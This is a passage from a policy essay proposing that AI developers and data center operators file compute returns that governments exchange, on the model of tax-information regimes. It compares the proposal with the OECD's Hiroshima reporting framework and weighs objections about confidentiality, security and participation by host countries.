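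FATCA's withholding got foreign banks to report because they needed access to American payments. Data center operators similarly need chips, so exporting countries could penalize those that file no return by refusing them new chips. The American remote-access rule already requires sellers to ask who a data center's customers are, and a filed return could become the standard way to answer.

Automatic exchange of compute data would work only if the United States joined. It has more than half of the world's hyperscale data center capacity, so its absence would leave a larger gap than it does in banking. Judging by FATCA, it may prefer to collect other countries' data without sending equivalent data in return.

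### The Hiroshima Process framework

AI developers already have one international reporting scheme. The Group of Seven (G7) began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. In February 2025, the OECD launched a reporting framework in which companies fill out a questionnaire about how they follow the code, including how they handle risk assessment, security, incidents and the labeling of AI-generated content. About twenty organizations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the OECD published their answers.

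| | Country-by-country report | Common Reporting Standard | Hiroshima framework | Draft compute return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Parent company | Banks and other financial institutions | Developer | Developer and operator |
| Content | Figures for each country | Balances and income | Written answers about policies | Chips, chip-hours, runs and energy |
| Who receives it | Tax authorities | Tax authorities | The public | AI authorities |
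| Second source to compare | None built in | The customer's tax return | None | The other party's return |
| Consequence of refusal | National penalties | National penalties | None in law | National penalties, and no new chips for operators |

Companies' answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire may help a verifier learn which policies they claim to have, but the answers do not include compute totals by country or documents from anyone other than the developer. Making the questionnaire compulsory would not change that. The OECD has working contacts with large developers through the framework and also runs the tax exchanges, so it would be a natural place to agree on a confidential form for reporting compute.

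### Objections

Developers will say that the return reveals trade secrets. A rival could infer from it when the next model is due, and some governments that received it would have AI companies of their own. Tax reports contain sensitive figures too, and governments have exchanged them for years. Two countries exchange returns only if each has selected the other, so Canada could also decline to send returns to China.

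Compute returns might still not stay confidential. By the end of 2026, some 6,000 multinationals with a presence in Europe will have to publish tax data they used to give only to the authorities, according to *Anticipatory effects of corporate tax shaming* (2026). Developers could reasonably expect similar pressure to make compute returns public, so any agreement should specify whether participating countries may publish them.

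The returns also pose a security risk, because a foreign intelligence service or saboteur who stole them could learn which operators host the most valuable training runs. Satellite images already reveal most of the largest sites, but not their tenants. To reduce the risk, the exchanged version can omit addresses and replace operators' names with numbers, while the host government keeps the list that matches them. Military training would almost certainly be exempt, and a developer with defense contracts might be tempted to label too much of its training as military.

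The small number of reporting companies is mostly an advantage. BIS expected its 2024 proposal to cover 15 companies at most. Even if the lower EU threshold brought in a few dozen more, officials could read every return and follow up every mismatch, which the IRS did not manage with 405 people. But with so few companies, a published national total could reveal one developer's figures, and researchers could not measure the rule's effect as they did in Denmark.

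Host countries have the strongest reason to object. Malaysia would pay to collect returns that mainly help other governments, and it might lose tenants to a neighbor that didn't take part, as tax havens apparently lost deposits to the United States. Computing is harder to move than money, because a customer needs thousands of connected chips and a building with enough power. But a neighbor with spare capacity could still take the next contract, so Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore would do better to join at the same time.

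Malaysia could also join and then check nothing, which would be harder to detect than an open refusal. It would have more reason to check if it received data in exchange, such as the returns of every foreign developer that sells in Malaysia. The bank standard gives data only to countries that can also send it. This has kept out some poorer countries, and Parrinello recommends relaxing the condition. A compute exchange could relax it from the start, since a country with no large data centers has nothing to report but may still have millions of people using the models.
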